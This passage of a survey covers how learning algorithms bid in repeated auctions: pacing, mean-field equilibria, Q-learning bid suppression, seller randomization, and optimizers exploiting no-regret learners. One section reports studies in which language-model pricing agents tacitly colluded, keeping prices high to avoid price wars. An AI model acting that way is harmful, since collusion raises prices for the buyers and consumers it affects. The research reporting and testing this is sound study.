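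This supports the model only moderately, because Vidal and Durfee chose the learning and change rates to fit the curves. The model also counts every wrong action equally. In an auction, a bid slightly off the best one costs almost nothing, so a high error by this measure needn't mean a large loss.

### Fast and slow learners

The ratio v/l suggests that treating a rival as fixed works if the rival learns much more slowly than the bidder. A branch of mathematics called *two-timescale stochastic approximation* makes this exact for learners whose steps shrink over time. Let the slow learner's step in round k be aₖ and the fast learner's be bₖ. The standard conditions are that

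- the steps of each learner add up to infinity, so that it can reach any strategy from any starting point
- the squares of the steps add up to a finite number, so that random noise eventually averages out
- aₖ/bₖ goes to zero.

Steps of 1/k for the slow learner and 1/k^(2/3) for the fast learner meet all three conditions. The slow learner's step is a tenth of the fast learner's after 1,000 rounds and a hundredth after a million.

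*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) applies the theory to a leader that learns slowly and a follower that learns fast. The leader looks almost stationary to the follower, while the follower seems to the leader to have already settled on its best response. So only the faster learner should treat the other as fixed, and the slower one should predict the other's best response.

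The pseudo-gradient algorithm treats the seller as settled and the rivals as fixed, which requires the seller to learn fastest, the bidder more slowly and the rivals slowest. Learning at three speeds is possible in principle, and *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) builds a method on it. But two bidders can't each learn faster than the other, so if both use the pseudo-gradient algorithm, at least one of them will treat its rival as fixed when that rival is learning at least as fast as it is.

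When both learners adapt at the same speed, neither approximation holds, and one has to analyse them together. Vidal and Durfee give an example in which two agents try to choose the same action. If each always switches to the other's last action, they keep swapping actions and never match. An agent with such a partner would do best to keep its own action fixed.

Even a slow rival eventually responds, which matters because Hu and colleagues designed their algorithm for a bidder patient enough to care mainly about the long run. Suppose the seller closes 2% of the gap to its new optimum each round and the rival closes 0.01% of the gap to its best response. If the bidder discounts future payoffs by 0.1% per round, then on a discounted average the seller has completed 95% of its adjustment and the rival only 9%, so simulating the seller and ignoring the rival's response is about right. At a discount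 of 0.001% per round, the rival's share rises to 91%. Treating rivals as fixed therefore suits a bidder that is patient relative to the speed of the seller's learning but impatient relative to that of its rivals. Hu and colleagues' derivation takes the discount to zero, which is outside that range.

### Many small rivals

In a large market, a bidder may be able to ignore how its rivals respond to its bids, even if they learn as fast as it does. Iyer, Johari and Sundararajan (2011), in *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions with Learning*, studied repeated second-price auctions in which bidders have to learn their own values. An advertiser, for instance, may not know how many clicks lead to sales. The standard game-theoretic solution requires each bidder to forecast exactly how every competitor will respond to each bid, and Iyer and colleagues consider this both intractable and implausible.

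In a *mean-field equilibrium*, each bidder instead treats the overall distribution of its rivals' bids as fixed and chooses its best strategy against that distribution. When all bidders do this, their bids must produce the distribution they assumed. Iyer and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists under mild conditions. They also proved that if all other bidders follow it, the most a bidder could gain by switching to another strategy shrinks to zero as the number of bidders grows.

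If a bidder treats its rivals as fixed, its best strategy is to bid its expected value plus what it expects to gain from learning more about that value. Suppose there are two rounds, and the highest rival bid in each is uniform on [0, 1]. The item is worth either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and winning once reveals which. In the second round, a bidder that still doesn't know its value bids 0.5 and earns 0.125 on average, while one that knows its value earns 0.17 on average. The information is worth the difference, 0.045, so the best first bid is 0.545.

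The seller in such a market can still benefit from predicting how bidders will behave. A reserve price makes bidders less willing to pay to learn their values. In numerical examples, Iyer and colleagues found that a seller who accounted for this could gain up to 15–30% more from setting a reserve than one who ignored it.

Iyer and colleagues also argue that fixed bid distributions match the information advertisers can see. For example, Google's bid simulator estimated the results of a bid from past aggregated data, which assumes the market stays the same for a while. *Infer Your Enemies and Know Yourself* (2019) adds that the distribution of bids keeps shifting until the bidders' learning rates fall close to zero, so a bidder should keep re-estimating it.

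A market with many rivals can still be volatile. If every rival changes with probability 0.2, Vidal and Durfee's formula gives a volatility of 0.18 for 99 rivals with an impact of 1/99 each, only slightly below the 0.2 for one rival with an impact of 1. The two values are close because the formula assumes that rivals' changes never cancel out, whereas the mean-field approach relies on fluctuations averaging out. However, a large market does reduce each bidder's own influence on the others, and the slow-change assumption ignores that influence.

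### Adaptive pacing

Budget software offers a practical case of bidders that change slowly and forecast nobody. Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, analysed a method they call *adaptive pacing* in repeated second-price auctions. A bidder with value v bids v/(1 + μ), up to whatever budget it has left. If it then pays z and its target spending per round is ρ, it updates

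μ ← μ + ε(z − ρ),

keeping μ between zero and an upper limit. The lecture notes *AI, Games, and Markets* give a step size ε on the order of 1/√T for T rounds. With 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.01. Suppose the target is 0.1 and the bidder currently bids 0.80 of its value. If it wins and pays 0.4, the fraction falls to 0.798, and if it loses, the fraction rises to 0.801. Rivals that pace this way change very little from one round to the next.

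If values and competing bids are drawn independently each round from fixed distributions, the bidder's average payoff approaches that of the best plan made with full knowledge of the future. If competing bids can follow any sequence, pacing guarantees only a fraction of that payoff, equal to ρ divided by the highest possible value. With a target ρ of 0.1 and values up to 1, this fraction is a tenth, and no method can guarantee more. Pacing therefore depends heavily on rivals being reasonably predictable, although real rivals are unlikely to produce the worst case.

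When all bidders pace their budgets at once, each faces conditions that change as the others adjust. In *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) compared a bidder with the sequence of pacing factors that would have made its expected spending equal its target in every round. Their bound on the bidder's regret grows with the total movement in those ideal factors, so the guarantee is better when rivals change slowly. In simulations based on auction data from Microsoft's Bing, with all bidders pacing together, regret against the best single factor grew more slowly than T^(3/5), where T is the number of rounds, so regret per round fell toward zero. But regret doesn't account for how rivals would have responded to a different factor, so these results don't rule out a gain from influencing them.

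Balseiro and Gur proved that, in suitable large markets where every bidder paces its spending, a bidder's maximum gain from switching to any other strategy becomes negligible as the numbers of auctions and competitors grow, even if that bidder has complete information. But *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021) describes the assumptions behind their proof of convergence as "fairly stringent".

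Having many competitors is not enough if a bidder keeps meeting the same ones. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024), which extends the method to auctions paid for in an artificial currency, sets a condition on each bidder's probabilities of meeting each of the others in a given round. The square root of the sum of their squares must shrink to zero as the market grows. If a bidder is equally likely to meet any of N others and meets five per round on average, this square root is 5/√N, which shrinks as N grows, but if it meets one particular rival every round, the square root is at least 1, however many other bidders there are.

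### A few large rivals

Many advertising markets don't meet this condition. Nedelec and colleagues point out that only a few companies bid in large ad exchanges. These companies bid against each other constantly, and one company's bids can affect another's.

A small change in a competitor's bid can shift the bids of a rival that paces its spending. Suppose a rival values every item at 1, has a spending target of 0.3 per round, and currently bids 0.8. Its only competitor always bids 0.3, so the rival always wins and spends exactly its target. If the competitor assumes that the rival will stay at 0.8, it will expect to keep losing if it raises its bid to 0.4. But the higher bid makes the rival pay 0.4 per round, so the rival overspends and lowers its bids until they hover around 0.4. It can then afford to win only about three rounds in four, and the competitor wins the rest at slightly less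 than 0.4. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) notes this effect of a losing bid on other bidders' budgets. In its experiments, bidders had little incentive to misreport their values or budgets, but only when enough of them took part.

Some rivals also change their bids in jumps. Suppose a first-price auction accepts bids in steps of 0.01 and a rival always values the item at 0.60. The rival's best response to a bid of 0.58 is 0.59, but if the other bidder raises its bid to 0.59, the rival has no profitable bid left and may drop to zero. Mean-based learners can behave similarly, holding one bid for a long time and then switching when another bid's total payoff overtakes it. Such a rival changes slowly on average, but a forecast that assumes no change fails when the rival jumps, which is when accuracy matters most.

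Finally, a rival may itself be predicting how others will update. Whether this hurts a bidder that holds its rivals fixed depends on how the rival uses its forecast. In the game between linear shaders, if the rival commits to 0.16, the bidder replies with 0.23 and earns 0.269. That is more than the rival's 0.230 and more than the 0.258 that each would earn if both committed to 0.16. But if the rival starts out truthful and lowers its bids in small steps, it stops at 0.43. The bidder then replies with 0.30 and earns only 0.205, less than the 0.217 it would have earned if neither had tried to influence the other.

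## Auctions in which every bidder learns

Even when no bidder forecasts how the others will learn, their algorithms influence one another, and prices can end up far from what auction theory predicts. Winners pay too little in second-price auctions with one common family of algorithms, and in first-price auctions with another.

### Reporting a value to a bidding agent

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied users who each enter a value into a software agent, which bids for them in a long series of auctions for the same kind of item. The values stay fixed, and no agent may bid above the value its user entered. In the main simulations, both agents use exponential weights and start out equally likely to make any permitted bid.

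Suppose the users enter 1 and 0.5 in a second-price auction. If both agents learned to bid truthfully, the first user would pay 0.5. In the simulations, the first user's agent soon wins every auction but pays only about 0.27 on average.

The price is low because the losing agent stops learning too early. At first, the higher agent sometimes bids below 0.5 and loses, so it learns to avoid such bids. The lower agent learns only from these rounds, in which a bid near 0.5 would have won at a profit but a smaller bid might have lost. Once the higher agent always bids above 0.5, every bid open to the lower agent earns zero, so the relative probabilities of those bids stop changing. The lower agent's bids therefore stay scattered between 0 and 0.5, with slightly more weight on the higher ones. The higher agent has no reason to lower its bids again, because it pays the same price whatever it bids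 above 0.5.

This gives users a reason to misreport their values to their own software. Suppose a user with a value of 0.4 faces a rival who has entered 0.5. If the user enters 0.4, the agent almost always loses, but if the user enters 1, the agent wins at an average price of 0.27 and the user keeps about 0.13 per round. Entering a number above 1 earns the user slightly more, because the agent then makes fewer low bids at the start and the rival's agent learns less. Exaggerating is profitable as long as the rival's entry is less than about twice the user's true value, since the average price is around half that entry.

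The rival can exaggerate too. Kolumbus and Nisan found many equilibria between the two users and no natural way to choose among them, so a user would have to forecast both what the rival will enter and how the rival's agent learns.

### Why truthful reports are best in first-price auctions

In simulated first-price auctions between a learning agent that values the item at 1 and another that values it at 0.5, the higher-value agent ends up winning almost every round at a price close to 0.5. It tries to win by as little as possible, but if it bids much below 0.5, the lower-value agent learns that it could have won at a profit and raises its bids, which forces the higher-value agent to bid more again.

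A user with a value of 0.4 now gains nothing from reporting a value of 1. The agent would win at about 0.5, and the user would lose 0.1 per round. For the users, the first-price auction between agents works like a second-price auction, in which truthful reports are best. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for all mean-based no-regret learners, provided the long-run distribution of their bids settles. The distribution settled in the simulations, though very slowly when the two values were equal.

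Low regret does not guarantee this outcome. In one of their examples, two bidders who each value the item at 1 always match each other's bids, using 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. Each wins half the time and earns 0.271 on average, while no fixed bid would have earned either of them more than 0.27. Neither has any regret, yet the seller receives an average of 0.46 instead of nearly 1. Algorithms can produce these bids by following an agreed schedule and switching to ordinary learning if the other bidder departs from it. To predict where the price will settle, a bidder therefore has to know what kind of algorithm its rival uses, not only that the rival has low regret.

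Truthful reporting also stops being best when a first-price auction sells two ad slots. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated learning agents bidding for two users with equal values, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the top one. The agents raise their bids together until the price is no longer worth paying, then drop to zero and start again. In the equilibrium between the users, one reports as high a value as possible and the other reports about 0.54 of its true value. The seller then gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% under truthful reports. Each user would prefer to be the one who exaggerates, but both lose money if both exaggerate.

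### How much the loser learns before it stops

In the second-price auction, the price depends on how much the losing agent learns before the winner stops making low bids. It therefore depends on the two agents' relative learning rates, as a small example shows.

Suppose the winner, with a value of 1, chooses between bids of 0.25 and 0.75, and the runner-up, with a value of 0.5, chooses between 0 and 0.5. Let p be the probability that the winner bids 0.25 and q the probability that the runner-up bids 0.5. The winner regrets a bid of 0.25 only when the runner-up bids 0.5, and then by 0.5. The runner-up regrets a bid of 0 only when the winner bids 0.25, and then by 0.25. If both use exponential weights with small learning rates, and ρ is the runner-up's rate divided by the winner's, then

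- the log-odds of p fall in proportion to 0.5q
- the log-odds of q rise in proportion to 0.25ρp.

Dividing one equation by the other shows that (1 − q)(1 − p)^(ρ/2) never changes. Both probabilities start at 1/2 and p eventually falls to zero, so the runner-up ends up bidding 0 with probability (1/2)^(1 + ρ/2).

| Runner-up's learning rate relative to the winner's | How often the runner-up ends up bidding 0.5 | Average price |
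|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.49 |

In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result for truthful auctions without randomness. If the winner learns at least as fast as the runner-up, the runner-up keeps bidding below its value however long the auctions continue. In many such auctions, including the second-price auction, a runner-up that learns faster than the winner converges to bidding its value.

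The change is sharp in the theory but gradual in the example, where some underbidding remains at any fixed ratio of learning rates. The theory covers ever longer series of auctions, with learning rates that shrink as the series lengthens. If the winner's rate shrinks like T^(−1/2) and the runner-up's like T^(−1/3), where T is the number of rounds, the ratio of the runner-up's rate to the winner's grows like T^(1/6). This ratio is 10 for a million rounds and has no upper limit, so the underbidding eventually disappears.

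A bidder that expects to win can use this forecast by bidding above 0.5 from the first round. This gives the runner-up nothing to learn from, so the bidder pays 0.25 in the example instead of the 0.32 it would pay if both learned at the same speed. To know how much it will save, the bidder needs to know the rival's learning rate relative to its own and how the rival starts, since it saves nothing if the rival starts out bidding truthfully.

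### Why randomizing the auction helps the seller

The seller can restore the runner-up's incentive to learn by occasionally letting it win. In a small share δ of rounds, the seller picks one bidder at random, draws a price uniformly between 0 and 1, and sells to that bidder at that price if its bid is at least as high. A runner-up with a value of 0.5 that bids b earns 0.5b − b²/2 on average from such an offer. It earns the most, 0.125, by bidding truthfully, compared with 0.094 for a bid of 0.25. Even if these offers are rare, the advantage of truthful bidding keeps accumulating.

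Aggarwal and colleagues proved that mean-based learners converge to truthful bidding in any auction where a truthful bid is strictly better than every other. They also showed how to give any truthful auction this property with a negligible change to its outcomes. Adding a little randomness to the simulated auction where the winner paid 0.27 would therefore bring the price close to 0.5 in the long run. Myerson's result that a second-price auction with a reserve price earns the most from identical bidders does not hold for mean-based learners.

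More randomness speeds up learning but costs revenue, because some items go unsold or to the lower bidder. If the learning rate is about 1/√T, the runner-up needs on the order of √T/δ rounds to learn, and the random offers lose revenue in proportion to δT. The losses from slow learning and from random offers balance at δ = T^(−1/4), so the total loss grows like T^(3/4). Aggarwal and colleagues proved that no truthful auction with fixed rules can improve on this rate by more than a minor factor.

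A seller can do much better by changing its rules once. If it runs a heavily randomized auction for about √T rounds and then switches to an ordinary second-price auction, its loss grows only like √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, this cuts the loss from about 32,000 rounds' revenue to about 1,000. The seller has to decide in advance when to switch, because bidders who could influence the timing might have a reason to bid untruthfully.

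Many markets already have some of this randomness. When bidders' values change every round, their ranking changes too, so the usual runner-up sometimes wins and keeps learning. Aggarwal and colleagues cite an earlier proof that in this case no-regret learners in second-price auctions learn to bid their true values. The low prices are therefore a risk mainly where the same bidder outranks the same rival for thousands of rounds.

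### Q-learning bidders

Q-learning produces the opposite pattern. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two Q-learning bidders that both value the item at 1 and choose from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95. Each usually makes the bid with the highest estimated long-run payoff, Q. After each auction, it updates the estimate only for the bid it made:

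new Q = 0.95 × old Q + 0.05 × (payoff + 0.99 × highest Q).

These results come from 1,000 experiments of 1,000,000 auctions each. In the second-price auction, both bidders ended up bidding 0.95, the single-round equilibrium. The first-price auction has single-round equilibria at 0.90 and 0.95, but its average revenue was only 0.24.

To see how low bids survive, suppose both bidders bid 0.20 in the first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.40 per round, so its estimate for 0.20 approaches 0.40/0.01 = 40. Then one experiments with 0.25, wins every time, and gradually switches to the higher bid. The other now loses and tries different bids until it also reaches 0.25. Each then earns only 0.375 per round, and the estimates for 0.25 fall towards 37.5. The estimates for 0.20 mostly date from when both bidders used it, so 0.20 looks better again and the bidders gradually return to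 it.

In a first-price auction, the winner saves money by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, which helps their bids meet again at a low price. The winner of a second-price auction saves nothing by lowering its bid. When Banchio and Skrzypacz started both formats with bids of 0.40, second-price bids rose to the equilibrium and first-price bids stayed low. When they steered the bidders' experiments towards lower bids, second-price bids also settled below the equilibrium.

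The bidders hardly experiment after the early rounds. The probability of a random bid starts at 2.5% and decays so fast that each bidder makes only about 125 random bids in a million auctions. First-price bids also stayed low over 100 million rounds when bidders kept a constant 0.1% chance of experimenting, so getting stuck doesn't seem to fully explain the low bids. In those rounds, bids cycled among several low levels instead of settling on one.

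Feedback about the winning bid largely removes the effect. When Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions, it also began telling buyers the minimum bid that would have won. A Q-learner with this information can update its estimates for all bids after every auction. Once the rival bids 0.25, the learner also lowers its estimate for 0.20, which would have lost. In 500 simulations with this feedback, bids ended up close to the single-round equilibrium. Banchio and Skrzypacz caution that more sophisticated learners, with a memory of recent bids, might use the same information to coordinate.

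A Q-learning rival is hard to forecast from its bids alone. Suppose both bidders are at 0.25 and one moves to 0.30 to win every round. Each loss lowers the rival's highest estimate by only 0.05%, so if its second-best estimate is 5% lower, it will lose about 100 times before trying anything else. In each of those rounds, the bidder who moved earns 0.70 instead of 0.375. But if the rival's second-best estimate is almost as high as its best, it will react at once. To predict the reaction, the bidder would have to know the rival's current estimates, how often it experiments, and whether it uses feedback about losing bids.

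### Collusion or an artefact of the algorithm

Collusion usually means that competitors hold back because they expect retaliation if they don't. These Q-learners have no memory of past bids beyond their estimates, so they can't follow a rule such as "bid high if the rival did so last time". Regulators care whether the low bids count as collusion, but how often such bids occur matters more to a bidder trying to predict its rivals.

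*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2023) reproduced the low bids and traced them to particular settings. In the original experiments, every estimate started at 100, more than any bid could ever earn. When the estimates started at zero and the bidders kept experimenting at a constant rate, bids converged to the equilibrium. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.25 also brought bids close to the equilibrium. This may be because, under the update formula, a loss then reduces the highest estimate by 3.75% instead of 0.05%, so bidders give up sooner on a bid that has stopped working.

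Bichler and colleagues also paired Q-learners with Exp3, a version of exponential weights for bidders that see only their own payoffs. The Q-learners then reached the equilibrium too, though slowly. All but a few of the other pairings of common algorithms also reached it. They conclude that algorithmic collusion in these auctions is the exception. They add that first-price auctions can earn less than second-price ones even in equilibrium, if bidders maximize return on investment instead of profit. A seller whose revenue falls after switching formats therefore can't assume that collusion is the cause.

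Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, varied ten settings at once in 1,024 runs with Q-learning bidders. Average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Increasing the number of bidders from two to four raised revenue by 21%. The fitted effects imply that first-price auctions earned about 0.06 more than second-price ones with two bidders and 0.05 less with four, and these differences cancel out in the averages. The 0.24 came from one specific combination of settings, so these results don't contradict it, but they show that it is a poor guide to Q-learning in general.

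Other algorithms gave different rankings of the auction formats. Second-price auctions earned more when the bidders were contextual bandits, which use information about the current auction to estimate each bid's payoff, while first-price auctions earned more when the bidders paced their budgets. Rawat calls the shortfall "bid suppression" to avoid assuming a cause, and warns that pacing can look like collusion in the data but require the opposite remedy.

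Research on sellers that set prices, where most of this debate has taken place, also suggests that the outcome depends on how the algorithms learn. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learners with enough random exploration do not collude, and finds little evidence that pricing software commonly uses Q-learning.

 

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can persist among Q-learners because play locks in once experimentation ends.

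*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) identifies a broad class of algorithms that cannot sustain high prices in a standard two-seller market. These algorithms learn to almost never use an action that has nearly always earned less than some other action. The class includes all mean-based learners but excludes Q-learners that remember past prices, because they may accept a lower payoff now to avoid a price war later.

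The theorem rules out none of the 19 bids in the first-price auction. It eliminates actions that earn less than some alternative whatever the rival does. If the rival bids 0.95, all lower bids earn zero, so only 0.95 could be that alternative. But if the rival bids 0.05, a bid of 0.95 earns less than any lower bid. For this auction, Bichler and colleagues cite a separate proof that mean-based learners reach the equilibrium if at least two bidders share the highest value.

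### Bidders that use language models

Researchers have returned to the question because language models need no long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pricing agents to maximize long-term profit, without suggesting that they cooperate. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and the result held with the newer model GPT-5.2. The researchers found similar behaviour in the first-price auction where Q-learners had bid low. To test the cause in the pricing experiments, they replaced an agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars, and its prices rose. Keeping prices high to avoid a price war is closer to the usual meaning of collusion than anything the memoryless Q-learners do.

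Language models do not always bid low. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked five models to maximize expected profit in standard laboratory auctions. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model among them, bid almost exactly at equilibrium in the first- and second-price auctions with private values. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid below their values in second-price auctions, where doing so can only reduce their profit. An instruction to think about the long term may explain part of the difference from the collusion experiments.

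Whether prices stay high also depends on the other agents. In the pricing experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices fell when one agent was less patient than the other, but not when the agents differed only in model size. A plain instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost.

Bidders that share a model can reduce the seller's revenue without bidding any lower on average, according to *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026). Suppose each of two bids varies randomly and evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. If they vary independently, the higher bid averages 0.533. If the shared model makes them vary together, the higher bid averages only 0.5, although each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases.

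A shared model also makes prediction easier in one respect. A bidder that knows which model its rival uses can run a copy and observe how it responds to different bids, much as the pseudo-gradient algorithm does with the seller's network. But the bidder would also need the rival's instructions, because Fish and colleagues found that changing a few seemingly harmless phrases in a model's instructions moved prices substantially.

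## Planning a whole campaign against a no-regret learner

A mean-based learner nearly always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, so anyone who knows its payoffs can predict its responses to a planned sequence of thousands of moves. The literature calls a player who exploits this an *optimizer*. An optimizer knows the other side's learning rule and chooses its whole sequence of moves to maximize its total payoff over T rounds. Unlike LOLA and its relatives, which look one step ahead, it may accept thousands of poor rounds to set up better ones.

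### Free items first, high prices later

Braverman and colleagues studied a seller who optimizes against a single buyer who learns. In their example, the buyer's value is 1/4 in half of all rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter, so it averages 1/2. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round.

The seller instead allows bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 0 wins nothing and costs nothing. A bid of 1 wins the item, which is free in the first half of the rounds and costs 1 in the second half. The buyer learns separately for each value. When its value is 1/2, it gains 1/2 from bidding 1 in each free round and loses 1/2 in each later round, so its total gain from bidding 1 stays positive until the end and it keeps buying. When its value is 1/4, the total rises by 1/4 per round and then falls by 3/4 per round, reaching zero two thirds of the way through, when the buyer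 stops buying.

| Buyer's value | Share of rounds with this value | Buys until | Average payment | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | two thirds of the way | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | the end | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | the end | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The seller earns 1/3 per round, a third more than with the best fixed price. A buyer who values the item at 1/2 pays twice that during half the game. It still has no regret, because neither bid would have earned it more than zero over the whole game.

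If the seller knew that the value was always v, it could take all of it by giving the item away for a share 1 − v of the rounds and then charging 1, but it would earn just as much by charging v in every round. The main theorem of Braverman and colleagues does not require the seller to know the value. By offering more possible bids, each with its own good and bad periods, the seller can keep a mean-based buyer buying in every round, whatever its value, and leave it with almost no surplus. Revenue then comes arbitrarily close to the buyer's average value, and the same schedule works for every value distribution.

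*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this to several buyers with the same value distribution. With more than one buyer, the seller can't give early items away to just any buyer, because it can collect the full value only if each item goes to the buyer who values it most.

These schedules lure the buyer into bidding more than its value, which it has no reason to do in an ordinary first-price or second-price auction. Against a buyer who never overbids, the seller's best plan is a first-price auction with a falling reserve. In the example, suppose the seller accepts only bids of 1/2 for the first third of the rounds and then accepts 1/4 as well. A buyer with value 1 could then save money by switching to 1/4, but the total for 1/2 is already higher, and the total for 1/4 catches up only in the last round. The buyer therefore bids 1/2 throughout.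 The seller earns 7/24, or 0.292, if the buyer buys whenever its totals are tied. Braverman and colleagues proved that, for some extreme distributions, a falling reserve can earn many times more than the best fixed price and still collect only a tiny part of the buyer's value.

### What an optimizer can earn in other games

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that an optimizer in a two-player game can earn almost its Stackelberg value per round against every no-regret learner. This holds as long as the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

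To do so, the optimizer repeats its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the best one for the learner. Suppose the learner would earn at least 0.05 less per round from any other response. A learner with total regret R can then choose other responses in at most R/0.05 rounds. For exponential weights with 100 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound Hartline gives limits R to about 4,300 over a million rounds. The learner therefore chooses another response in at most 9% of those rounds. Over 100 million rounds, the share is less than 1%. In the first-price auction between linear shaders, a bidder who keeps its fraction at 0.28 will earn close to 0.192 against any rival that runs a no-regret algorithm over its own fractions.

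In some games, an optimizer can do much better than this by changing its behaviour over time. The table adapts an example from Deng, Schneider and Sivan. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff followed by the learner's.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

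The Stackelberg value is zero. The optimizer profits only if the learner plays Right while Bottom is more likely than Top, but a learner that expects this prefers Middle. If the optimizer instead plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second, a mean-based learner starts by playing Left, which builds up a small positive total payoff. That total vanishes soon after the switch to Bottom, leaving Right with the highest total, zero. Middle would earn the learner 1 per round after the switch, but it would have lost 1 per round throughout the first half, so its total stays below zero until the end. The learner therefore plays Right for almost the entire second half, and the optimizer averages about 0.99 per round.

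The learner's ordinary regret is about zero here, because no single action would have earned more over the whole game. But its *swap regret* is large. Swap regret compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each action with another. Playing Middle whenever it played Right, for example, would have earned the learner about 0.5 more per round.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that an optimizer cannot beat its Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret per round goes to zero. If the learner has no swap regret, then in the rounds where it played Right, Right must be nearly the best response to the optimizer's average behaviour. The optimizer could have earned about as much by committing to that average, so it earned no more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same argument covers the rounds with every other action. If the learner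 has only two actions, low ordinary regret guarantees low swap regret, so the limit applies to any no-regret learner. It also applies when the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

### A rival bidder as the optimizer

When the optimizer in a first-price auction is a rival bidder rather than the seller, it has fewer ways to manipulate the learner because it can't change the rules. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, proved that the rival can't average more than its Stackelberg value against a mean-based no-regret learner whose value is fixed and publicly known.

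That value can still be substantial. Suppose both bidders value the item at 1 and the learner wins ties. In the ordinary equilibrium, bids are close to 1 and profits are close to zero. The optimizer can do better by committing to random bids. It bids 0 with probability q and spreads its other bids so that the probability of bidding x or less is q/(1 − x), for x up to 1 − q. A learner that bids x in this range wins with that probability and keeps 1 − x when it wins, so its expected profit is q for every such bid. If the optimizer bids 0 slightly more often, 0 becomes the learner's best bid, and the optimizer wins whenever it bids above 0. The optimizer's payoff is highest when q = 1/e, or about 0.37. It then bids up to about 0.63, and both bidders earn about 0.37 per round.

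The optimizer can't earn more by varying its bids over time, although a seller can by varying its prices. Replacing the losing bids in any sequence with zeros loses the optimizer nothing, and it can only lower the learner's bids, because the learner faces weaker competition. Every bid in the new sequence is either a zero or a winning bid. The learner earns nothing against the winning bids, and it could have beaten the zeros most cheaply by bidding 0. Always bidding 0 would therefore have earned the learner at least as much as it did earn. Since the learner has no regret, 0 must be nearly its best response to the whole mix of bids, and the optimizer could have done about as well by committing to that mix from the start. The full proof also adds a short run of zeros at the beginning to settle near-ties.

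The argument fails if the learner's value changes from round to round and only the learner sees it. Suppose the optimizer's value is 1 and the learner's is equally likely to be 2 or 4. A learner with a higher value gains more from winning, so the optimizer has to bid more cautiously to keep the learner bidding 0. By direct calculation, the best commitment earns 0.213 against a learner whose value is always 2, and 0.115 against one whose value is always 4.

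If the optimizer must choose one commitment for both values, the cautious one is best and earns 0.115. The bolder one earns 0.213 when the value is 2 but nothing when it is 4, because at that value the learner bids at the top of the optimizer's range. Over many rounds, the optimizer can start cautiously and become bolder.

| Rounds | Optimizer's bids | Learner with value 2 | Learner with value 4 |
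|---|---|---|---|
| First 61% | 0 | bids 0 | bids 0 |
| Next 15% | above 0, few enough to keep both at 0 | bids 0 | bids 0 |
| Last 24% | above 0, up to 0.79 | bids 0 | starts to bid more |

This plan earns at least 0.149 per round, 30% more than the best single commitment. The learner judges each bid by its record over the whole game, so the cautious period keeps the learner's bids low while the optimizer is already collecting profits. Rubinstein and Zhao used the same idea with a longer list of possible values, each twice the last. The optimizer's advantage over its Stackelberg value then grows at least in proportion to the length of the list.

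### Computing the best plan

These plans were all designed by hand for particular games. To study the best plan in general, Deng, Schneider and Sivan represented the learner as a point in space. The point's coordinates are the differences between the total payoffs of the learner's actions, and its position determines what the learner plays. The optimizer's moves shift the point, so a plan is a path through the space. They left open how to find the best path.

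Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, solved the problem exactly for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Their learner uses *replicator dynamics*, the continuous-time version of exponential weights. Suppose it has m actions and a learning rate of η, and let hᵢ be the total that action i would have earned by the end. The learner's actual total works out as

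(1/η) · ln[(e^(ηh₁) + … + e^(ηhₘ))/m],

and the optimizer earns the negative of this. Only the final totals appear in the formula, so the order of the optimizer's moves makes no difference, and it can do equally well by playing the same mix of actions throughout. An efficient algorithm can find the best mix.

Planning gains an optimizer little in a zero-sum game. Each player can guarantee itself a certain average payoff per round, called the value of the game. Over all rounds combined, an optimizer can earn at most ln(m)/η more than this guarantee, where m is the number of actions and η is the learning rate. With 10 actions and a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is about 230 points, however long the game lasts.

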